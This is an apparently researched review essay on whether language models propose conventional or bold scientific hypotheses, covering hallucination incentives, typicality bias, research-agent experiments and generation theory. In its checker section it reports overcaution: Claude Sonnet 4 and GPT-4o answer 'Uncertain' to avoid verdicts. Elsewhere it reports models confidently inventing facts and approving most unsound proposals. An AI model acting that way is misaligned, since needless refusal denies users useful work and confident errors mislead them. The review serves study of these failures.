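Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. They gave each model the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked it to propose a new idea, with a motivation and a method. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

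The models kept proposing to connect things:

| | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| The motivation is to link separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| The method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| The main step is to "integrate" something | 2.4% | 34.2% |
| The main step is to "replace" something | 9.1% | 0.9% |

The last two rows cover only two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro's mix of motivations was the closest to the human mix, but more than a third of its ideas would have to change category to match it.

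Combining distant fields can be adventurous, but a proposal to integrate two methods often makes no definite prediction, because almost any result can count as partial success. A claim that one component causes a failure, and that replacing it will fix the failure, is easier to refute. Chen and colleagues did not rate the ideas for falsifiability, so this difference is only a reason to suspect that the kind of idea the models propose most often is also a cautious one. They did rate how precisely each idea identified a mechanism or limiting factor, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above the human papers, so an idea can be quite specific and still follow the models' usual pattern.

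The instructions told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which may have encouraged bridging. But the models still preferred bridging when the researchers changed the prompt, and when they gave two models summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts. A more serious problem is that the human ideas came from finished papers, whose authors had been able to run experiments, drop what failed and respond to reviewers, while each model had a single attempt.

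Letting a model reason for longer narrowed its ideas. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B proposed to link separate lines of work 71.1% of the time, up from 49.7% with it off, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 52.2% to 59.1%. Reasoning models ranged more widely in the survey, but the two results could both hold because they rest on different measures. Bao and colleagues measured how much hypotheses from different models differed in meaning, whereas Chen and colleagues counted the kinds of idea within one model. A model could write about many subjects and propose to integrate something in each of them. The thinking test also covered only two models.

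### Agents that do their own research

In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and their colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists*, which reports a twelve-week experiment with 936 AI agents. Maier describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). People at 35 real laboratories chose the topics and provided computers and budgets, and the agents were meant to do the rest. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, so that other agents could check the results by running code. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

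Two Gemini models compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for rigour and for keeping their claims in line with the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty. Because LLM judges matched experts poorly in the survey, this small difference is weak evidence that the agents' studies were less novel.

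The gap was much larger in a closer comparison of studies on continual learning, the agents' most common subject, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it worse at old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, phenomenon or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. Similarly, 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the best existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves. However, all the human papers had been accepted by major conferences, whose reviewers look for novelty, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection.

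Only 22.6% of the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The agents may have taken risks, but they might also have chosen poor hypotheses or reported failures that people would have left unpublished. The experiment gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Of the 552 abstracts with null results, 68% wrongly treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed.

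Using many agents did not guarantee varied ideas either. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also reports that research agents have covered a narrower range of questions than people have.

### AI in grant proposals

Most scientists who use AI still decide what to propose, so it is unclear whether a model's tendencies affect their research. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, looked for such effects in applications to the two main US government funders of basic research, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They analysed the abstracts of about 131,000 funded grants and 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities. To estimate how much of an abstract a language model had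 written or edited, they compared its words with those in abstracts from 2021 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of them.

One study ranked grant abstracts by how far each was in meaning from those the same agency had funded the year before. Grants with a lot of AI involvement were less distinctive than grants with little, by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. At the NIH, more AI involvement was also associated with a funding chance about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited papers.

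These findings are correlations. To allow for the possibility that conventional scientists simply use AI more, Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same scientist and found the same pattern. But a scientist might also turn to AI for routine or rushed proposals, which would have been less distinctive anyway. Or a model might replace unusual wording with standard wording and leave the idea unchanged, so that the abstract looks closer to its predecessors than the project is. The researchers acknowledge that their method detects AI in the text of an abstract and can miss its use in thinking up the project. Finding out whether AI makes proposals more conventional would require an experiment that assigns it to some applicants at random and has experts compare the underlying ideas.

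### An AI refutes two hypotheses

The strongest evidence that AI can be adventurous comes from mathematics. In the 3SUM problem, a computer receives a list of n numbers and must decide whether any three add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n². In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, the computer must find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had improved on these methods only slightly, without lowering either exponent. Many computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower them, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

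*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent alone would cut the work on 3SUM by less than 2%. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, so even a small one refutes them.

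Researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths, and they took this as a sign that the triangle problem was hard. Claude found a fast algorithm for a lopsided version, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the others. This version amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product matter. Claude modified Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for computing the whole product so that it skips operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's result, and Claude verified the main theorems in Lean.

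An expert who believed the hypotheses would have given this idea a very low prior probability. It was also easy to refute, since one mistake in the analysis could have invalidated it. The researchers write that "the hypotheses were made to be tested" and do not treat the result as a defeat for their field. Because of the links between problems that once seemed to prove them hard, the faster method now applies to many of them.

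### The model or the check?

The other studies in this section looked at typical output, while the refutation is a single success. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving such a problem at each attempt, a scientist who rated five attempts would probably see nothing special. But a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and a proof checker could pick it out. Some of the difference between Claude's result and the survey may therefore come from trying many ideas and keeping only the one that works.

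The availability of a decisive check can't fully explain Claude's result, because mathematicians had one too. Anyone who found a faster algorithm for 3SUM in the past few decades could have proved that it was faster, but nobody did. Claude must have contributed better ideas than earlier attempts did, or more of them. Bao and colleagues surveyed no Claude models, and most of the models they surveyed were at least a year old when Claude's result appeared.

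Better models don't seem to be enough either. The agents in the 35 laboratories mostly ran on Claude models, though not necessarily the one that solved 3SUM, and they could test ideas quickly by running code. They still introduced few new concepts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a six-day study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same open problems as two human teams. The agent did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers because neither made real progress.

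Running code can show that a program scores 80% on a test, but not that the test was worth inventing. For 3SUM, people had already defined success as any exponent below 2. The agents usually had to find a worthwhile question within a broad topic and decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. So the evidence that AI can be bold is strongest where someone has stated a precise problem and a computer can verify the answer, and much weaker where the AI has to choose the problem.

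None of these studies gave the same model the same problems with and without a decisive check. A researcher who did this and counted every proposal, including the failures, could measure how much the check adds. No such check exists for hypotheses about drugs or societies, so most of the ideas that models propose in those areas will reach people roughly as training taught the models to produce them.

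## Why does training reward both confident guesses and conventional ideas?

Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Yet when language models propose hypotheses, they often stay close to familiar ideas. A model can be overconfident about facts but cautious in the ideas it proposes, because different parts of training encourage these two behaviors.

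Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model, called a base model at this stage, learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences and tasks that a program can grade.

### Why base models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a birthday that the text never gives. It will still supply a date after "She was born on", because a date usually follows those words in the text it imitates.

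To make this precise, they compare writing valid statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the simpler task if it accepts the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misjudgement rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false answers, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If a model can do no better than chance on the test, it misjudges half the statements, and nearly all its answers about birthdays will be wrong.

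How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Alan Turing used the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample missed. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

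The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses at random, and no chance if it says "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

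OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below shows what each model would score per 100 questions if one point were deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
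| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to choose the penalty according to how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model with probability p of being right can expect a score of

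p − (1 − p)L.

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the grader sets L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score under plain grading is 0.6, so it should answer. With the penalty, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, its expected score with the penalty is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

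Examiners have penalized wrong answers for decades. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds the idea of an open rubric, where the question includes the scoring rule. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. If the rule is hidden, a model has to adopt one level of caution for every situation, and a grader who wants a different level will mark it down.

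A rerun of the SimpleQA comparison showed that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from caution rather than a lack of knowledge. Without a stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, behind o4-mini's 20.6%. When the prompt explained that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

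The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers were inconsistent. This check reduced errors, but it also lowered the accuracy of all four models, in Gemini 3 Pro's case from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about the headline score would have rejected it. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty from 0 to 9. (At a penalty of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

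Stating the rule did not eliminate overconfidence, however. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The newer GPT-5.5 shows a similar pattern. According to Live in the Future, it reached a record accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge, in spring 2026, but still hallucinated nearly nine times in ten when it did not know the answer.

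These experiments changed the prompts and scoring of finished models, but not their training. They show that accuracy scores can discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Measuring that would require training the same model under both kinds of grading.

### Why familiar answers win

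Accuracy grading needs questions with known answers. For other requests, developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train the model to produce more of what people choose. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They explain this bias using well-established findings from cognitive psychology and report evidence of it in preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the key result is that annotators tend to favour the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the two responses are equally correct.

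A little algebra shows how this bias narrows a model's output. A common form of preference training maximises the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best solution gives each response y a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where p(y) is its original probability and r(y) is its reward. Now suppose the reward is the response's real usefulness plus a bonus for typicality, α ln p(y). If several responses are equally useful, their new probabilities are proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes that power greater than 1, so common responses gain at the expense of rare ones.

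Suppose a base model proposes three equally good hypotheses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and α equals β. The power is then 2, so training changes these shares to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The rarest hypothesis nearly disappears, although nobody thought it was worse. Collecting more preferences from the same kind of annotator wouldn't help, because a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce their bias.

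The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that were supposed to choose evenly among several options produced the same one in more than 94% of calls. The models could describe the even distribution correctly but could not sample from it, a failure the paper traces to post-training on instructions.

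Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, asks the model to list possible responses with a probability for each. This can restore some variety without retraining, which suggests that post-training hides some alternatives without erasing them. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling worked about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse.

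*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes combinations of model and dataset that produce too much variety rather than too little. In some model families, preference training removes the most variety, but in others it is the earlier stage, in which the model imitates example answers. Typicality bias is therefore a likely cause of mode collapse, but not the only one.

### How alike are different models?

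If annotators everywhere prefer familiar text, models from different companies might converge on the same responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for this convergence by giving 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

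A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison overstates convergence, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format and so will look similar even if their ideas differ. Using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, they found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some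 convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

The models did favour one idea when asked for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in the older answers from Jiang and colleagues. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has a reliable sample of what people would write today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

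They also tested whether better prompts would help, telling models to act as a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The embeddings became more varied, and the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be due to chance. Asking for originality seems to change the wording more reliably than it adds ideas.

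Jiang and colleagues also tested how well reward models and LLM judges match human ratings. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and the models' scores matched the average ratings less well when people disagreed with one another. The answers were to everyday requests, but if the same holds in science, reward models will be least reliable on ideas that divide experts, as many bold hypotheses do.

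### Does preference training push science towards consensus?

The position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model the field's consensus, because published research over-represents successful results and accepted theories. Annotators who know the same literature then prefer answers that agree with it, so preference training moves the model further toward the consensus. Adding an AI critic does not solve the problem, because the critic can only choose among the ideas the model has produced.

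Their running example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid electrolyte in a lithium battery. They worry that models will keep suggesting well-studied families, such as garnet-type materials like LLZO, and neglect unfamiliar chemistries.

To look for convergence, they gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers in materials science and biology. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them, so similar answers were desirable. In the other, it read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it. Each model gave ten answers per paper.

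The new hypotheses were less alike than the recovered ones, but models from different companies still gave similar suggestions. In materials science, the average similarity was 0.64 across companies and 0.72 among repeated answers from one model. In biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of one added less than one distinct hypothesis, raising the estimated effective number from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

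This is useful evidence of convergence but little evidence of its cause. Bisht and colleagues report no comparison with base models, so the similarity could have existed before preference training began. By their own account, the scientific literature would produce some of it. They also report no hypotheses from scientists who had read the same papers. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection also applies, since any two proposals to extend one paper will share much of its vocabulary.

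Preferring familiar text also differs from preferring accepted science. An annotator who prefers a smooth, familiar style might still choose a radical hypothesis written in that style. Typicality bias would disadvantage the hypothesis only if its content also made the text less likely under the base model. This seems plausible for an unfamiliar battery material, which rarely appears in the model's training data in sentences about good electrolytes, but the experiment did not test it.

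Bisht and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Kirk and colleagues, who found in 2023 that preference training reduced the diversity of a model's output. But in Bao and colleagues' survey, reasoning models gave more varied hypotheses than other models, even though they go through extra post-training. So post-training need not narrow a model's ideas, and its effect may depend largely on what it rewards. To test this directly, researchers could give one model the same papers before and after each stage of training and have experts count the distinct ideas it proposes.

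### Should a wrong conjecture cost points?

An error penalty makes sense for birthdays, where a wrong date is useless. A request for a conjecture is different, because the person asking may want an idea that is probably false. The pharmacologist's three possible answers would earn these expected scores:

| Answer | Probability | Plain grading | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects inflammation | 90% | 0.90 | +0.60 |
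| Lowers the protein | 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Receptor hypothesis | 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, a model should give the vague answer, and abstaining would be better than giving either of the others. Training on such scores for every kind of request would therefore discourage bold hypotheses, including those the model had correctly labelled as long shots.

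Removing the penalty is not enough, because the vague answer still scores highest under plain grading. The answer to a question about a birthday must include a day and a month, so a model has to be specific to earn the point. An open research question can be answered vaguely, and a model can improve its chance of being right by claiming less. The same grading rule can therefore encourage a model to invent a birthday and to answer a research question with a truism.

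Kalai and colleagues allow for requests where falsehood is acceptable, such as those for fiction. They also recognise that not every answer is right, wrong or "I don't know", and in their 2026 paper they suggest adapting evaluations to phrases such as "I would guess". Conjectures need that kind of treatment. Unlike fiction, a conjecture is meant to be tested, so whoever proposes it should still be accountable for the stated probability. If a trial refuted the receptor hypothesis, it would be fair to penalise an assistant that had presented it as fact, but not one that had given it a 5% probability.

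## Does suppressing hallucination make a model less inventive?

A program that answered every request with "I am a language model" would never hallucinate. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, use this example to show that a model can easily avoid falsehoods by saying almost nothing. Avoiding them while still producing a wide range of answers is harder. Theorists have studied whether a learner can do both in a simple mathematical game, and experimenters have tested whether methods for reducing hallucination also make models less creative.

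### A guessing game

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defined the game. An opponent secretly picks one language from an infinite list that the learner can consult. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all even numbers. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal every one. After each turn, the learner names a string it hasn't seen, and nobody tells it whether that string is in the secret language. The learner succeeds if, from some turn onwards, it names only strings that are.

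Suppose every language on the list is an evenly spaced sequence of whole numbers that goes up forever, and the opponent reveals 10 and 16. The spacing could be 1, 2, 3 or 6, but the sequence must also contain 22, 28 and 34, so the learner can safely name these numbers without knowing which sequence is secret. If the secret language were all the whole numbers, the learner would always be right but would name only one number in six.

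Other lists have no such safe set, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm looks for small candidates. On turn t, it checks which of the first t languages on the list contain every string revealed so far. Such a language is critical if it lies entirely inside every earlier language that also contains those strings. The algorithm then names a new string from the last critical language, which is also the smallest critical one. If the list began with the whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8, and the opponent had revealed 8, 24, 40 and 56, the algorithm would name another multiple of 8. If the secret language were the even numbers, that answer would be valid, but it would come from only a quarter of the language.

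This narrowing makes the algorithm reliable. If an earlier language lacks any string in the secret language, the opponent must eventually reveal that string, which eliminates the earlier language. Once all such languages are eliminated, the secret language is critical, and every critical language after it lies inside it. But the learner can never tell when it has reached this stage, so it keeps moving to smaller languages.

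In the example, the opponent would eventually reveal 2, which rules out the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. But a list might also contain, for every finite set of numbers, a language made of that set plus the multiples of a million. One of these sparse languages will always fit the numbers revealed so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early mistakes, when its candidates are too large, to hallucination, and they compare the later shrinking of its candidates to mode collapse.

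### Can a learner be both valid and broad?

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most interesting lists, a learner that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time cannot both stay valid and be able to produce every unseen string of the secret language. Today's language models write this way. If such a learner could do both, someone could identify the secret language by comparing the learner's possible outputs with the languages on the list. But E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most lists, no method can reliably identify a language from valid examples alone, because a language that is too large still contains every valid example and no example can rule it out.

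Examples of invalid strings remove this obstacle. The learner can start with the first language on the list and move down whenever an example contradicts its current choice. A wrong language either lacks a valid string or contains an invalid one, so some example will eventually refute it. After finitely many changes, the learner reaches the right language and stays there, which lets it be both valid and fully broad. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as evidence for the value of human feedback in post-training. In science, refuted hypotheses could serve as the invalid examples, but researchers publish too few of them.

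Without invalid examples, a learner can still produce a large part of the language. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings of the secret language in a fixed order and measured the share of the first N strings that the learner ever names, as N grows. For the 2024 algorithm, this share can fall to zero. Their new algorithm stays valid and guarantees a share of at least 1/8, partly by occasionally returning to larger languages. No learner can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the language from the start, because the opponent can always take the first string that neither has named. Kleinberg and Wei have since proved that a learner can guarantee 1/2 for every list of this kind. Validity therefore doesn't require the endless narrowing seen in the 2024 algorithm.

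A model that produces half of all valid statements in biology might still produce almost none in immunology. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require the learner to cover a share of every sufficiently large region of the language. If the strings lie along a line, the largest guaranteed share can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list of candidate languages, and one learner can achieve the best guarantee for every language on the list.

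In two or more dimensions, a learner may have to favour some languages over others. Kleinberg and Wei constructed a list of languages on which one learner guarantees 1/4 for a particular language and another guarantees 1/2 for all the rest. But if a single learner guarantees x for that language and y for the rest, x + y cannot exceed 1/2, so a learner that guarantees 1/4 for the first can guarantee at most 1/4 for the others.

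Tolerating mistakes does not always increase breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages for which no amount of hallucination does. But *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that a learner that must produce the most important strings promptly cannot eliminate mistakes, though it can make them rare.

These theorems apply to scientific hypotheses only loosely. In the game a string is either valid or invalid, and the learner cannot say that a string has a 5% chance of being valid. If "valid" meant "true", a clearly labelled long shot that failed its test would count as a hallucination. It makes more sense to call a hypothesis valid if it is coherent, fits the existing evidence and could be refuted. A false hypothesis could then be valid, and a hallucination would be a proposal that rests on an invented fact.

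Breadth also differs from boldness, since a learner could cover half of a language and still produce mostly truisms. The guarantees apply only in the long run, in a setting where an opponent may choose misleading examples. They refute the general claim that avoiding falsehoods must shrink a model's range to almost nothing, but they do not establish how much variety a real model would lose.

### Three ways to reduce hallucination

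*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that creativity and factual accuracy conflict, because the mechanisms that produce original text also produce plausible falsehoods. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, also expected methods that reduce hallucination to reduce creativity. They tested three:

- In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the draft, answers them and then revises.
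- Decoding by contrasting layers uses the fact that a model processes text in a series of layers. It compares the next-word predictions of an early layer and the last one, and favours words that gain probability between them.
- Retrieval gives the model relevant documents to read before it answers.

They applied these methods to five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One benchmark has 199 programming problems, with growing lists of techniques that the model must avoid. It scores divergent creativity, the production of different ideas, as the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. The other benchmark asks for stories that meet up to 39 constraints and measures how rarely phrases repeat. The results below are percentage changes from the same model's score without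 the method, so a rise of 12.5% would take a score from 20 to 22.5.

| Method | Divergent creativity in code | Divergent creativity in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | Up to about +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B; about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| Contrasting layers | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B; −3% to −2% for the others |
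| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

None of the methods had much effect on convergent creativity, which meant writing correct programs within the rules or coherent stories that met the constraints. So this experiment does not support the idea that reducing hallucination always reduces creativity. But most of the changes are small, and each is an average of only three runs. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

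The measures are also only loosely related to scientific hypotheses. The code score gives credit for an unusual technique even if the program doesn't work, and the story score can reward new wording for an old idea. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that both tasks are only proxies for proposing hypotheses. They also did not determine why chain of verification helped. Its questions may have prompted new ideas, or the model may have benefited from a second attempt.

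Banerjee and colleagues investigated why contrasting layers hurt creativity. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its program would be unusual. The early layers, whose predictions the method subtracts, gave the best results. When they instead strengthened the layers most closely linked to creativity and weakened those least linked to it, divergent creativity rose in the Llama and Qwen models without harming convergent creativity. The original loss may therefore come from how this method works rather than from removing falsehoods.

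None of the three methods trains a model to abstain. An error penalty like the one Kalai and colleagues propose would encourage abstention, which could affect hypotheses very differently. Checking systems already provide some evidence of the danger.

### Checkers that avoid a verdict

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested five models in systems where AI agents propose claims, criticise them and try to refute them. The tasks covered biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and the novelty of scientific ideas. These systems missed many more true claims, because models often answered "Uncertain" instead of giving a verdict that might be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious in this way.

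The benchmark's main measure was the false discovery rate, which is the number of false claims approved divided by the total number approved. Say a checker receives 100 claims, of which 30 are true:

| Checker | True claims approved | False claims approved | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Uncertain" | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| Approves only the safest claim | 1 | 0 | 0% |
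| Takes some risks | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| Approves everything | 30 | 70 | 70% |

The second checker has a perfect false discovery rate but misses 29 of the 30 true claims, and the one it approves may well be obvious. The third has a worse rate but is much more useful to a laboratory that can test its 30 approved claims. A false discovery rate therefore means little without the share of true claims that the checker approved, and preferably a separate figure for claims experts had thought unlikely.

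Declining to answer can still be valuable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that withholding low-confidence answers about scientific claims greatly reduced the risk of error, even when the models' accuracy barely improved. A doctor who needs a reliable verdict would benefit, but the gain comes from choosing which questions to answer, so it doesn't show that the model can recognise more true hypotheses.

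In *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake by approving nearly every claim, and 75% of the claims it approved were false. A checker that approves everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it receives, so GPT-5.4 may have filtered out very little. Every model's false discovery rate also rose when it repeatedly refined its own work. Chain of verification also relies on a model checking itself, so it may increase variety without making the ideas more accurate.

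*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency to approve too much. It tested 12 leading models on real research proposals from a set of 1,099, whose soundness had been labelled using peer reviews. Under ordinary instructions, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals. Harsher instructions reduced these mistakes but made the models reject many more sound proposals.

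### Are hallucinations conjectures?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also cites a theoretical argument that improvisation requires hallucination. On this view, an unexpected link between two ideas is the same kind of output whether people call it a falsehood or a hypothesis, so a model that stops producing such falsehoods will also stop producing such hypotheses.

Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) explored this idea in a small project at a Spanish secondary school, reported in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*. One AI agent produced speculative ideas, and others criticised them using web searches, filtered the criticism and rated the results. The project compared this system with a single direct answer, an answer the model revised itself, and three versions of the system, each with one part removed. Each of the six methods ran 30 times, 20 on removing salt from seawater and 10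 on parliamentary deadlock.

Criticism changed the ideas. One direct answer proposed moving seawater with electric and magnetic fields, which would replace the pump but leave the salt in the water. The full system proposed using cyclopentane to form ice-like crystals that exclude salt and float to the surface. But on average, 66% of the hypotheses from simple self-revision met the project's standards for both structure and novelty, compared with 44% for the full system and 14% for direct answers.

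The project tested only two problems. An AI model rated the feasibility of the ideas, and a program judged their novelty by comparing words. The full system also used far more computation than a direct answer. More importantly, no version changed how prone the agent proposing ideas was to hallucinate, so the comparison cannot show that hallucination helped. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes only that speculation can be useful when criticism and evidence constrain it, and that hallucination is not useful by itself.

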